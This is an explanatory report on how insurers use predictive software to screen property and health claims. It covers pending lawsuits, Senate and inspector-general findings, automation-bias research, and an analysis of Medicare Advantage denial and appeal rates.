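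The plaintiffs in the Hursh case, who have described the alleged practice in most detail, say State Farm's claims department identified roof payments as a major source of loss, looked for ways to reduce them and set up a special wind and hail team. Property Insurance Coverage Law, a blog by lawyers for policyholders, cautions that courts have not established all of these allegations and that State Farm vigorously disputes any improper scheme. An insurer may legitimately try to stop paying for roofs that hail did not damage. State Farm's internal documents would help show whether it was doing that or applying a stricter test than the policy contains.

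Judges have begun to order the release of such documents. In another Oklahoma case, brought by Don and Brenda Foster, a judge ordered State Farm to produce internal underwriting and claims records, according to Trellis' *Oklahoma Judge Orders State Farm to Turn Over Internal Records*. Rabb (2026) reported in *State Farm Must Give Up Trade Secrets in Claims Lawsuits* that the Alabama Supreme Court required the company in August 2026 to disclose claims-handling procedures it considers trade secrets, with a court reviewing the disclosure.

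### Scoring claims for fraud and complexity

Before anyone prices the damage, an insurer may run the claim through a model that estimates how likely it is to be fraudulent. Typical inputs include:

- how recently the owner bought or increased the coverage
- earlier claims by the same household
- whether weather records show hail at that address on that date
- how long the owner waited to report the damage
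- contractors or phone numbers that also appear in suspicious claims
- words and phrases in the adjuster's notes

A model trained on past investigations weights details of a claim and produces a score. Simpler systems use fixed rules, such as sending every claim in a policy's first 60 days to an investigator. Insurers also sort claims by complexity, since a kitchen fire needs more expertise than a broken window. The industry calls claims that staff barely handle "no touch" or "low touch," and the rest "high touch." A low-scoring claim may be paid within days. A high-scoring claim may require the owner to supply receipts, answer more questions and allow a second inspection.

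Accurate screening helps honest owners because most of them are paid sooner, and it lowers premiums by catching people who fake damage. But fraudulent claims are much rarer than honest ones, so even a fairly accurate model flags many honest people. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims, 500 of them fraudulent, and its model flags 80 percent of the fraudulent claims and 10 percent of the honest ones. It flags 400 fraudulent claims and 950 honest ones, so about 70 percent of the flagged claims are honest.

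The insurer may still find this worthwhile. If each investigation costs $500 and each fraudulent claim is worth $10,000, it spends $675,000 to save as much as $4 million. That calculation leaves out the delay to the 950 honest owners.

A model can also reinforce its own mistakes. Suppose two towns each have 1,000 claims, of which 50 are fraudulent. If investigators check 400 random claims in one town and 100 in the other, they will find about 20 frauds in the first and five in the second. A model trained on those results would estimate that fraud is four times as common in the first town, and the insurer would send even more investigators there. The Center for Economic Justice, a consumer group, told state regulators, "You can't find fraud in a claim you don't investigate." Checking a random sample of low-scoring claims everywhere would correct the error.

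### Huskey v. State Farm

Jacqueline Huskey and Riian Wynn, two Black homeowners in Illinois, accuse State Farm of using a screening system that subjects Black customers' claims to more scrutiny than white customers'. Huskey filed the case in December 2022, and Wynn joined it the following March in the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023). They want to represent Black policyholders in six Midwestern states whose claims involved extra paperwork, at least three contacts with claims staff or a wait of more than a month.

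Hail damaged Huskey's roof in June 2021. She says she heard nothing for more than a month, and that the adjuster who came in August refused to inspect the outside of the roof. State Farm agreed to pay for interior repairs nearly four months after she filed. The roof kept leaking into her kitchen and two bathrooms.

Wynn's case comes closer to a controlled comparison. In March 2022 a storm tore the roof membrane off her townhouse and the three attached to it. A white neighbor in one of those townhouses also had State Farm coverage and filed on the same day. Wynn says State Farm asked her for more documents and inspections, took about three months longer and covered less of the repair. She counted at least 50 contacts with its staff over eight months. But two adjusters could handle neighboring houses differently for many reasons, and one pair of claims isn't enough to establish a pattern.

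The plaintiffs rely on a 2021 survey by the polling company YouGov of 648 white and 151 Black homeowners with State Farm policies in Illinois, Indiana, Michigan, Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin.

| Respondents who reported | White | Black | Gap | Chance of a gap this large by luck, according to the plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment within a month | 39% | 30% | 9 points | Under 5% |
| A request for extra materials | 46% | 64% | 18 points | Under 1% |
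| Three or more contacts with staff | 49% | 58% | 9 points | Under 10% |

The evidence is strongest for the gap in paperwork. If the survey is treated as a simple random sample, the true racial gap in paperwork is probably between about 9 and 27 points, and the gap in speed between about 1 and 17. The survey also asked how each claim turned out, but the plaintiffs do not report a racial gap in outcomes. Their case is about burden and delay, and they allege that State Farm delays many more claims than it denies.

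The survey cannot show what caused the gap. The published comparison does not adjust for the type or size of the damage, and a leaking roof takes more paperwork than a stolen bicycle. Human adjusters could also have produced the gap without any software. Huskey and Wynn argue that the screening system is the only plausible cause because every claim goes through it, but people also handle every claim.

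The plaintiffs inferred their account of the system from public statements by State Farm and its suppliers. State Farm has disclosed that it licenses a tool that searches the text of claim files for signs of fraud. Duck Creek, which sells software for sorting claims by how much handling they need, named State Farm among its largest customers. The plaintiffs believe these tools use data that stand in for race, such as ZIP codes, or learn from biased past investigations. They also cite a State Farm patent on setting premiums, in which the company acknowledges that biased training data can produce biased models.

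State Farm asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that federal law leaves insurance to the states, that the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged a discriminatory effect, and that the Fair Housing Act did not cover the conduct. On September 11, 2023, Judge Virginia Kendall dismissed part of the case and let the central claim continue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*. She held that one section of the act applies because homeowners insurance is closely enough connected to the sale of housing. She also found that the plaintiffs had cited statistics and adequately linked them to State Farm's algorithms. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so she did not decide whether the system discriminates. She dismissed Huskey's request for an order changing State Farm's practices because Huskey was no longer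 a customer.

After State Farm filed its answer on October 9, 2023, the two sides fought over what it had to disclose. The plaintiffs wanted broad access, while the company wanted to limit the first phase to machine learning and artificial intelligence. In February 2024 Magistrate Judge Sunil Harjani set a scope between the two, allowing questions about any algorithmic tool that separates potentially fraudulent or complex claims from simple ones. He postponed disclosure of the company's claims data, which could confirm or refute the survey, to a second phase. He noted that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether such tools existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure."

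That April another magistrate judge temporarily stayed subpoenas to seven outside companies, including Duck Creek, Salesforce and Verisk. In January 2025 the court granted State Farm a protective order and denied the plaintiffs' motion to compel discovery. The Clearinghouse reported that discovery was still under way on February 19, 2026, and still listed the case as open when it updated the docket in June 2026. More than three years after Huskey sued, the court had not certified a class or decided whether State Farm's software treats Black customers differently.

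Analysts could settle much of this with the claims data. They could compare Black and white customers with similar damage, then check whether the gap appears when the software scores the claim or only after an adjuster takes over. They could also test the software directly by giving it pairs of claim files that differ in only one detail.

### What delay costs when the insurer eventually pays

Suppose an owner needs $30,000 to fix a roof and waits eight months for it. If she borrows the money on a credit card at 20 percent, she pays $4,000 in interest. If she waits, rain may cause further damage, and the insurer may argue that she should have prevented it. The insurer earns about $800 by holding the money at 4 percent, which may not cover the staff time spent on a slow claim. It gains much more if the owner gives up or accepts less because she needs cash.

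Delay can also use up other coverage. Homeowners policies pay for temporary housing only up to a limit, and often for a set time, so a late decision about repairs leaves less money for the months of construction. In one of the California files, a man whose house had burned down sent State Farm a signed lease in April 2025. The company did not validate his claim for $18,000 a month until July, so he had to find another way to cover the rent. Its own staff acknowledged internally that it should have paid promptly.

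Owners also risk being told the wrong deadline to sue. California gives them 24 months after a declared emergency, twice the usual time. Examiners found 11 files in which State Farm's notice gave the limit as one year. An owner who had waited nine months for a decision would have believed she had three months left to sue instead of fifteen.

### What the public can learn about property claims

The federal government publishes the number of denials by company for Medicare Advantage and insurance marketplace plans, but nothing comparable exists for homeowners insurance. Each insurer files an annual report with state regulators, the Market Conduct Annual Statement, which lists how many claims it closed with and without payment, how long they took and the number of lawsuits. The NAIC publishes statewide ratios from these reports but keeps each company's figures confidential. The reports were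 not designed to show which claims a model flagged or how it scored them, though state regulators have begun to test a separate tool for questioning insurers about AI.

The number of claims closed without payment is a poor measure of denials. It includes claims for damage below the deductible, claims the owner withdrew and claims someone closed by mistake. The California files contain an example of each, and State Farm maintains that a claim below the deductible is not a denial. The measure also misses underpayment, because an owner who receives $1,000 for half a roof counts as paid.

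Examinations of claim files are more informative because someone reads the documents. In California, examiners found 20 unreasonably low settlement offers in 220 files, or about 9 percent of files if each was in a different one. State Farm accepted 15 of these findings, or about 7 percent of files on the same assumption. These figures are the nearest thing to a public error rate for property payments, but they have several limits. The department opened the examination because of complaints, and it did not examine a comparable insurer at the same time. It chose equal numbers of smoke, open and closed claims, although the groups differ in size. The examiners also checked whether each file followed the rules, which is narrower than re-estimating every repair.

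## How human reviewers use the software's output

Insurers answer most criticism of these systems by saying that a person decides. UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns Aetna, all told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations this, and its majority staff conceded that the claim "may be true as a technical matter." How much human review helps patients depends on what reviewers see, how much time they have, what their employer measures and how often they depart from the software's output.

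### What reviewers see

Reviewers who issued denials at CVS could see notes showing what the company's predictive tools had recommended. CVS told Senate staff that it did not direct reviewers to read the notes or base decisions on them. Hiding the notes until reviewers had decided would have been a stronger safeguard.

UnitedHealthcare approved a tool in April 2021 that points reviewers to passages in the medical record. According to committee minutes, the tool is "never a valid source to justify approval or denial." In internal tests, it cut six to ten minutes from each review. When committee members asked whether it might introduce bias, they were told that the doctor or nurse was responsible for verifying the evidence. That check would not catch passages the tool had left out.

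The file can also lack important information before any reviewer opens it. In April 2022 naviHealth instructed the staff who took requests by phone not to "guide providers" or give them answers to its questions. The rule is reasonable, because coaching would let a facility say whatever wins approval. But a caller who forgets to mention an infected wound may get no hint that it matters, and the physician who later reads the file will not know about it.

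### How much time they have

About 1,500 care coordinators on continued stays and 460 prior authorization staff can refer cases to naviHealth's 122 medical directors, according to UnitedHealth Group. Calculating the minutes a physician spends per decision also requires the hours physicians spend on reviews and the number of cases they decide, including approvals.

Suppose each medical director works 1,800 hours a year and spends two-thirds of that time on cases. Together they have about 8.8 million minutes. The result then depends almost entirely on the volume:

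| Physician decisions per year | Basis for the volume | Minutes per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 75,000 | UnitedHealthcare's prior authorization denials for post-acute care in 2022 | 117 |
| 340,000 | One decision for each nursing facility request that UnitedHealthcare and Humana received in 2022 | 26 |
| 740,000 | One decision per stay, if all 1,500 coordinators had 27 patients who each stayed 20 days | 12 |

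The 75,000 figure is too low because it leaves out coverage that ended during a stay, referrals that physicians approved, and patients of other insurers. The 740,000 figure is probably too high, since it is more than twice the number of requests from the two large insurers. The headcount is from 2026, while the volumes are based on data from 2022 and 2023. Staffing figures alone are therefore consistent with both careful and hurried review.

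UnitedHealth has agreed to give the plaintiffs in the nH Predict lawsuit data on how many notices ending coverage it issued. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) asked UnitedHealthcare in a July letter for the same number, as well as how many people review post-acute requests and how many of those reviewers are doctors. Even with those answers, an average review time could mislead. Physicians who spent one minute on half of their cases and 51 minutes on the other half would average 26 minutes. Only a log of the time spent on each case would show which reviews were hurried. At Cigna, a disputed figure of about a second per claim pointed to hurried reviews.

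One coordinator told Ross and Herman (2023) that a typical caseload had recently grown from 27 patients to 40. In a 40-hour week, that reduces the time available per patient from about 89 minutes to 60, which has to cover collecting records, attending meetings and calling families. The coordinator said it was impossible to do all of this properly.

CVS planned for a similar increase in workload. In January 2019 it expected prior authorization requests for procedures in its Medicare division to rise by 16 percent that year and the team reviewing them to shrink from 242 people to 220. Each reviewer would have 28 percent more requests and less time for each, unless the automatic approvals CVS was developing absorbed the increase.

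### The 1 percent target

In 2022, naviHealth set care coordinators a goal of keeping patients' nursing home stays within 3 percent of the days nH Predict had estimated, according to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained. For 2023, it tightened the goal to less than 1 percent. One document listed this goal among one coordinator's performance goals. A presentation to a larger group tracked monthly results, which met the target early in the year but missed it in the summer.

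The target applied to a coordinator's patients as a group. If the software allotted 100 days to ten patients, they could stay 101 days in total. If one of them caught pneumonia and needed ten more days, the others would have to leave a combined nine days early. The 2023 goal also counted short stays, in which a patient soon returns to the hospital or chooses to recover at home. Those stays freed up days for other patients, which made the target somewhat easier to meet than it sounds.

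The limit was still too tight for one coordinator. The ten patients in the earlier nH Predict example needed 200 days of care in total. If the software gave each of them the median of 17 days, it would allot 170 days, and a coordinator who secured every day Medicare owed them would exceed that by 18 percent.

Using the average of 20 days would remove that gap but not the effect of luck. A coordinator with 27 patients at a time would see about 490 a year. With needs as varied as in the example, chance alone would typically move the total by about 2.3 percent in either direction. The coordinator would miss the target about one year in three without making a mistake. Reducing the typical variation to 1 percent would take about 2,600 patients. Such a target could help a company check its forecasts, but it is a poor measure of one employee's judgment.

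naviHealth's own defense is close to this. A spokesperson said that the target was based on company-wide data and was one of several measures. If a coordinator missed it, supervisors would look into the reasons, but they would not apply it to an individual patient or judge an employee by it alone.

Three former coordinators, two of them anonymous, described it differently, saying that supervisors focused intently on length of stay and that they could lose their jobs for missing the target. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for failing to meet goals that included length of stay. It also faulted her for filing documents late, which she attributed to her caseload. Her case is evidence that missing the target counted against her, but not that it alone would have led to her firing.

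Lynch also described a 78-year-old man recovering from knee surgery who could not yet climb the stairs in his home when his projected discharge date arrived. Her manager told her to ask the facility whether it had taught him to go up and down the steps while sitting. The question appalled the facility's rehabilitation director. But Lynch acknowledged that Medicare's rules did not seem to support a longer stay, so ending his coverage may have been correct.

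Other instructions also pushed coordinators toward the estimated date. A training document told them to raise the tentative discharge date on their first visit and to discuss it again 24 to 48 hours before a denial. Families need time to prepare, but a coordinator who has this second conversation already expects the physician to issue a denial. According to the former coordinators, managers also asked what had gone wrong when a patient appealed, because an appeal usually added several days to the stay.

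The pressure they describe fell on the coordinators, who choose which cases to refer, not on the physicians who decide them. UnitedHealth says it will produce documents showing that medical directors' pay does not depend on how many requests they approve or deny. STAT (2026) reported that a court has ordered the company to disclose how it trained and assessed naviHealth's staff on nH Predict.

Personnel files may not show whether naviHealth disciplined people for departing from the software's estimate. Julie Karger, a human resources director at UnitedHealth Group, swore that the files leave out managers' notes and generally leave out informal reprimands. The record of a firing may contain little more than a code for "involuntary." Emails, performance plans and the monthly presentations are more likely to contain the reasons.

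### What the Senate investigation found about pressure

The Senate staff reviewed more than 280,000 pages from the three insurers and concluded that, in some cases, insurers "may be pressuring human reviewers to follow the recommendations of predictive technologies." They relied partly on Ross and Herman's reporting for the performance targets, so the two investigations are not fully independent. They also suggested that informal pressure is unlikely to appear in official documents, which is plausible but makes the claim about pressure harder to test.

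The documents the Senate staff obtained contain some direct evidence of incentives. In January 2022 a CVS employee listed the rate at which staff refer requests to doctors as something to work on that year. The employee's boss replied with an email that, as the Senate staff read it, tied success in reducing unnecessary referrals to the doctors' denial rate. There is an innocent reason to link the two, because if doctors approve most of the cases they receive, nurses could have approved those cases themselves. But the link also makes the referral process look like a failure when a doctor finds good reasons to approve care.

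Humana's documents show that an insurer can influence reviewers without any predictive software. In late 2021 it held two training sessions, each with more than 100 reviewers, on long-term acute care hospitals, which treat patients who are critically ill for long periods. In both sessions the correct answer was to deny the sample request, and one presentation stressed that these hospitals are a "high cost intervention." Humana's denial rate for these hospitals rose from 39.9 percent in 2020 to 61.4 percent in 2022.

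Most of that rise may have other causes. Humana had relaxed its requirements during the pandemic, and its denial rate in 2019 was already 57.3 percent. The sessions also taught criteria in common use, and other Humana training included cases that reviewers should approve. The fair comparison is with 2019, and from then the rate rose about four percentage points over three years. That increase coincided with the training, but the training may not have caused it.

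### Experiments on automation bias

A reviewer may follow the software even when nobody pressures them to. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it enough. Researchers usually test for it by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and comparing their decisions with those of people who received better advice or none.

Qazi and colleagues ran such a trial in 2025, described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Each worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the recommendations were sound. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. Diagnostic accuracy averaged about 85 percent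 in the first group and 73 percent in the second. The training evidently did not protect physicians from the errors, although the sample was small.

Earlier experiments found the same effect with older software. In a 2012 review of the medical research, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt estimated that wrong computer advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct grade about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

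Explaining a model's output to reviewers may not help them much. Jabbour and colleagues, also in 2023, tested 457 hospital clinicians on written cases of patients with sudden breathing failure. The clinicians were right 73 percent of the time on their own. Advice from a standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 points if the model also highlighted the part of the X-ray it had used. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. The biased model's highlights sometimes marked irrelevant parts of the image, which should have exposed the bias, but accuracy still fell by 9.1 points when clinicians saw them.

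Officials do not always trust a computer more than a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, and compared how closely people followed the same prediction from an algorithm and from a human expert. They found no greater deference to the algorithm. Their test was narrower than the medical ones because it would not detect over-reliance in someone who accepts any confident advice, whatever its source. The final experiment took place soon after a national scandal over an algorithm that had wrongly flagged families for benefits fraud, which may have made officials warier.

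None of these participants were insurance reviewers. A claims physician sees many similar cases and may learn where the software goes wrong, which could reduce the effect. A large caseload or a target tied to the software's estimate could increase it. The radiologists also did not have to explain to an employer why they disagreed with the suggestion.

### When human review improves decisions

Reviewers sometimes catch the software's mistakes. In 2020, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a computed risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault had caused the system to show wrong scores for some families, which created a natural experiment. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They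 could do this because they also had the caller's account and the family's records.

Human reviewers can also do better with software than without it. Sweden's MASAI trial, whose results Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025, randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their mammograms either read by two radiologists, as usual, or sorted first by software. The software sent the images with the highest risk scores to two radiologists and most others to one, and it marked suspicious areas. This approach found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual method, with almost the same rate of false alarms and 44 percent fewer readings. An insurer could sort requests in a similar way, but the trial aimed to find disease, and no one gained from missing it.

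In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined results from 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. When people were better than the AI on their own, however, the combination tended to beat both. This suggests that a claims reviewer adds most when she knows something the software does not, as the coordinator does when she learns on day 13 that a patient's wound is infected. A target that discourages her from acting on that information removes much of the benefit of having her there.

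### Why agreement is ambiguous

Suppose the software makes a recommendation on 1,000 requests and gets 900 right. Three reviewers handle the same files:

| Reviewer | Agreement with the software | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every recommendation | 100% | 900 |
| Overrides 60, all of them software errors | 94% | 960 |
| Overrides 60 chosen at random | 94% | 852 |

The two reviewers each agreed with the software 94 percent of the time, but one made 108 more correct decisions than the other. High agreement may mean that the software is good or that the reviewer is passive, and frequent disagreement may come from careful work or poor judgment.

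In 2021, UnitedHealthcare tested a model that decided which requests to approve automatically and which to send to staff. Reviews became faster and denials increased. According to internal committee minutes, the extra denials came from evidence against approval that the original reviewers had missed. That may be right, and a tool that finds such evidence prevents wrongful payments. But reviewers who trusted the tool too much would also work faster and deny more. The company could have tested the two explanations by having physicians decide the same requests without seeing the model's output. It could also have checked whether the test turned up missed evidence in favor of approval.

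How often reviewers agree with one another is a useful baseline for judging whether software influences them. In June 2020, seven Humana reviewers considered the same request for a long-term acute care hospital, and four voted to deny it and three to approve it. Two reviewers picked at random from that group would agree only 43 percent of the time. At a similar session the month before, the vote was six to one, which gives 71 percent. These were only two training cases, and Humana may have chosen them because they were hard. But if reviewers disagreed this often on their own and then accepted the software's answer 98 percent of the time on comparable files, the software would almost certainly be influencing them.

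### Measuring whether review is real

The most direct way to test how the software affects reviewers is to have them record a decision before and after seeing its output. Suppose they change 50 of 500 decisions. If independent physicians judge that 30 of the changes corrected a mistake and 20 introduced one, the software helped overall but also caused 20 errors. An audit of only the final decisions would not show either effect.

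Whether reviewers see the software's output before or after making their own judgment also affects accuracy. In 2024 Agudo and colleagues had people judge fictional criminal defendants with help from a supposed AI system that was sometimes wrong. Wrong advice reduced accuracy more when participants saw it before making their own judgment. But Fogliato and colleagues found in 2022 that radiologists who committed to a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. An insurer could therefore have reviewers decide first on a random sample of cases instead of all of them.

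An insurer can plant errors to test whether reviewers are paying attention, much as airport scanners have long inserted images of fake weapons into the X-rays of real bags. It could take closed files on which independent physicians agree, attach a wrong recommendation and put them in the normal queue. Suppose 40 files of patients who qualify for care carry a recommendation to deny, and 40 files of patients who do not qualify carry a recommendation to approve. If reviewers catch 12 of the wrong denials and 34 of the wrong approvals, they would have wrongly denied care to 28 patients and wrongly approved it for only six. An insurer that looked only at the total, 46 overrides in 80 files, could miss this imbalance and conclude that its reviewers were healthily independent of the software.

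For the same reason, an insurer should report overrides separately by direction. For nH Predict, that would mean counting how often coordinators asked for more days than the estimate, how often they asked for fewer and how often physicians agreed in each case. Lynch and the other former coordinators said that physicians refused most requests to extend a stay, but gave no numbers. An auditor could use a lopsided result to decide which files to read first, but it would not prove bias, because the estimates might be too generous.

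When CVS tested a model for approving hospital and nursing facility stays in 2019, it counted as mistakes only automatic approvals of requests that its own staff thought it should have denied. The mistake rate was 1.5 percent with the model set to maximize savings and 2.1 percent with it set to maximize approvals. This definition treats the staff's decisions as correct. If the staff had wrongly denied a valid request, the model's approval of it would count as a mistake, but sending it to reviewers who denied it again would not.

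In late 2021, Humana came close to a proper test of what influences reviewers' judgments when it polled them before and after each training session on long-term hospitals. The Senate report gives the number who voted in each poll but not how they voted. An insurer could test software the same way by polling reviewers before and after they see a recommendation, if the test included cases that should be approved.

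## What denial and reversal rates show

Only an insurer can plant errors in its own files or poll its own reviewers. Outsiders have to work with counts of how many requests insurers denied, how many denials patients appealed and how many appeals succeeded. They cannot tell from these counts whether a particular denial was right, but they can set limits on how many denials could have been wrong and roughly test the claim that software increased denials.

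### Medicare Advantage requests in 2024

Every Medicare Advantage insurer reports its prior authorization decisions to CMS. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) puts the total for that year at 52.8 million. Insurers denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7 percent, compared with 6.4 percent in 2023 and 7.4 percent in 2022. These denials include partial ones, as when a doctor asks for 14 therapy sessions and the insurer approves 10. In about 73 percent of the denials, the insurer refused the whole request.

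Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials. Insurers reversed 80.7 percent of those, again in full or in part.

A denial rate depends on what an insurer chooses to review as well as on how strictly it reviews. Multiplying KFF's figures for requests per member by the denial rates gives a different picture of four large insurers:

| Insurer | Requests per 100 members | Share denied | Denials per 100 members |
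|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | 100 | 12.8% | 13 |
| Humana | 220 | 5.8% | 13 |
| Elevance | 300 | 4.2% | 13 |
| Centene | 290 | 12.3% | 36 |

UnitedHealth denied three times the share of requests that Elevance did, but members of the two companies had requests denied equally often. Elevance probably requires approval for more routine care, which it nearly always grants. Centene is the outlier, and it also reversed 95.5 percent of the denials its members appealed.

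An insurer can raise its denial rate by reviewing fewer requests. Suppose it denies 80 of 1,000 requests, or 8 percent, and then stops requiring approval for 300 that it always granted. It now denies 80 of 700, or 11.4 percent, though no patient is worse off. UnitedHealthcare announced in May 2026 that it would drop the approval requirement for 30 percent of the services that had one, as Snowbeck (2026) reported in *Report finds high denial rates at UnitedHealth, two other Medicare Advantage plans*. If those were mostly services it always approved, its denial rate will go up.

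Traditional Medicare denied 22.9 percent of about 628,000 approval requests in fiscal 2024, partly because at the time it required approval only for a short list of services, many with a history of overuse.

### Why the 2025 figures look higher

A federal regulation requires insurers in several markets to post their prior authorization figures, starting with those for 2025. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) compiles figures from 14 insurers, each with at least 2.5 percent of its market. Medicaid managed care, one of the three markets, consists of private plans that states pay to cover people with low incomes. The marketplace figures cover individual policies sold in states that use the federal site HealthCare.gov.

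| Market, 2025 | Standard requests denied | Urgent requests denied | Appealed standard denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 10% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 12% | 47% |
| Marketplace | 18% | 16% | 43% |

The denial rate in Medicare Advantage seems to have jumped from 7.7 percent in 2024 to 12 percent in 2025, but much of the jump may come from a change in method. For 2024, KFF could divide all denials by all requests. For 2025, insurers had to post only percentages, so KFF averaged those, weighted by each insurer's membership.

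With 100 members each in 2024, UnitedHealth and Elevance would together have denied about 25 of 400 requests, or 6.4 percent. Averaging their denial rates by membership gives 8.5 percent, because the two rates count equally even though UnitedHealth, whose rate was higher, would have handled only a quarter of the requests.

The 2025 figure also covers only the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers, which have 69 percent of members, and separates standard requests from urgent ones. Insurers may have become stricter as well. UnitedHealth's denial rate went from 12.8 percent of all requests to 17 percent of standard ones, and changes in how companies are weighted cannot explain that difference. But the percentages alone don't show whether UnitedHealth refused more care or stopped reviewing care it used to approve.

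Weighting may also explain part of the fall in the reversal rate from 80.7 to 67 percent. Kaiser Permanente reversed only 40 percent of appealed denials in 2025. Because its members file few appeals, Kaiser would barely affect a rate pooled across all appeals, but it would have more effect on an average weighted by membership.

The gap between Medicare Advantage and the other two markets may come from automatic outside review. When a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and the federal health department's inspector general has suggested that this makes plans review the first appeal more carefully. UnitedHealth is an exception, since it reversed 81 percent of appealed denials in Medicaid, where outside review isn't automatic.

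Self-funded plans run by private employers don't publish prior authorization data. If the stroke patient in the first example belongs to one, these figures will not include his denial.

### Claims denied after treatment

For care already given, HealthCare.gov insurers reported denying 19 percent of bills from doctors and hospitals in their networks and 37 percent of bills from outside them, or 20 percent overall, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*.

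Insurers attributed few of these denials to medical judgment. According to Becker's Payer Issues' *10 ACA insurers with the highest claim denial rates*, they gave medical necessity as the reason for 5 percent of denials, a missing approval or referral for 9 percent, administrative reasons for 25 percent and "other" for 36 percent. If the 5 percent applies to in-network claims, insurers denied about one in 100 of those claims as medically unnecessary.

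Software like PxDx could account for more or fewer denials than that. An insurer that denies a vitamin D test over a wrong diagnosis code might record the denial as medical necessity, administrative or "other," and the "other" category is seven times the size of the medical necessity one. Appeals also provide little evidence about errors. KFF's *HealthCare.gov Insurers Denied Nearly 1 in 5 In-Network Claims in 2023* found that members rarely appealed that year, and that insurers often upheld the denials that were appealed.

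### Care after a hospital stay

The most detailed figures on the kind of care nH Predict is used for come from the HHS Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG). In June 2026 it published two studies of requests processed in June 2024 by 19 Medicare Advantage companies, which had 29.3 million members, or 86 percent of the program's total.

HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) reports that Medicare Advantage companies denied 12 percent of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, with rates from 0.4 to 23 percent. Patients appealed 18 percent of the denials, and the companies reversed 95 percent of those. Awesome Capital's *Private Medicare Denies Long-Term and Rehab Care at Exceedingly High Rates* (2026), a repost of a MedPage Today story, gives the counts as 109,400 requests, about 13,500 denials, 2,445 appeals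 and 2,313 reversals.

UnitedHealth received roughly 1,030 of the appeals, or 42 percent, and reversed 99.7 percent of them. The other companies together also had a high reversal rate, about 91 percent.

naviHealth handled half of all the requests, for its parent and for other insurers, and denied 14 percent of them. Insurers that did the work themselves denied 11 percent, and other contractors denied 9 percent. When patients appealed naviHealth's denials, the insurers reversed 97 percent.

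Insurers and contractors denied 40 percent of requests for skilled care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11 percent for everyone else. Some insurers said these residents could return to their nursing home and have a nurse or therapist visit, according to LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*. Others doubted that some residents, such as those with severe dementia, could take part in daily therapy. Either reason could justify a denial in a particular case, but a poor outlook for recovery alone does not, because Medicare also covers skilled care that only keeps a patient from getting worse.

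HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers the two more expensive kinds of facility. Across all 19 companies, insurers denied 54 percent of requests for rehabilitation hospitals and 65 percent for long-term hospitals. The three largest insurers were stricter than most of the others:

| Share of requests denied, June 2024 | Rehabilitation hospitals | Long-term hospitals |
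|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | 66% | 71% |
| Humana | 54% | 72% |
| CVS Health | 51% | 80% |
| The other 16 companies | 41% | 42% |

naviHealth processed more than a third of the requests for these hospitals and denied them at higher rates than other contractors or insurers did, according to Healthcare Dive.

AHIP, the insurers' trade group, replied that the studies ignored well-known waste in this kind of care. That claim has some support from HHS OIG's own earlier work. Snowbeck reports an estimate that traditional Medicare paid rehabilitation hospitals $5.7 billion in 2013 for care that was not reasonable and necessary. Hospitals earn more from these stays and insurers save by refusing them, so a high denial rate could result from strict insurers, overreaching hospitals or both.

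Reversal rates are also hard to interpret. Insurers reversed 43 percent of appealed rehabilitation denials overall, but Humana reversed only 14 percent and Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan 86 percent. Humana's first decisions may be sounder, or its appeal reviewers may defer more to the first decision, as the second Cigna doctor did over Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D test.

### Between 9 and 98 percent

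For every 1,000 Medicare Advantage denials in 2024, patients appealed 115. Insurers reversed 93 of those and upheld 22. Nobody reviewed the other 885 again.

If all 885 were correct, and every reversal corrected a mistake, then 9.3 percent of denials were wrong (0.115 × 0.807). If all 885 were wrong, the share was 97.8 percent. The same arithmetic for care after a hospital stay uses the appeal rates that KFF reported from the inspector general's studies:

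| Requests | Denials appealed | Appeals reversed | Share of all denials reversed | Share wrong if every unappealed denial was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| Rehabilitation hospitals, June 2024 | 31% | 43% | 13% | 82% |
| Long-term hospitals, June 2024 | 36% | 36% | 13% | 77% |

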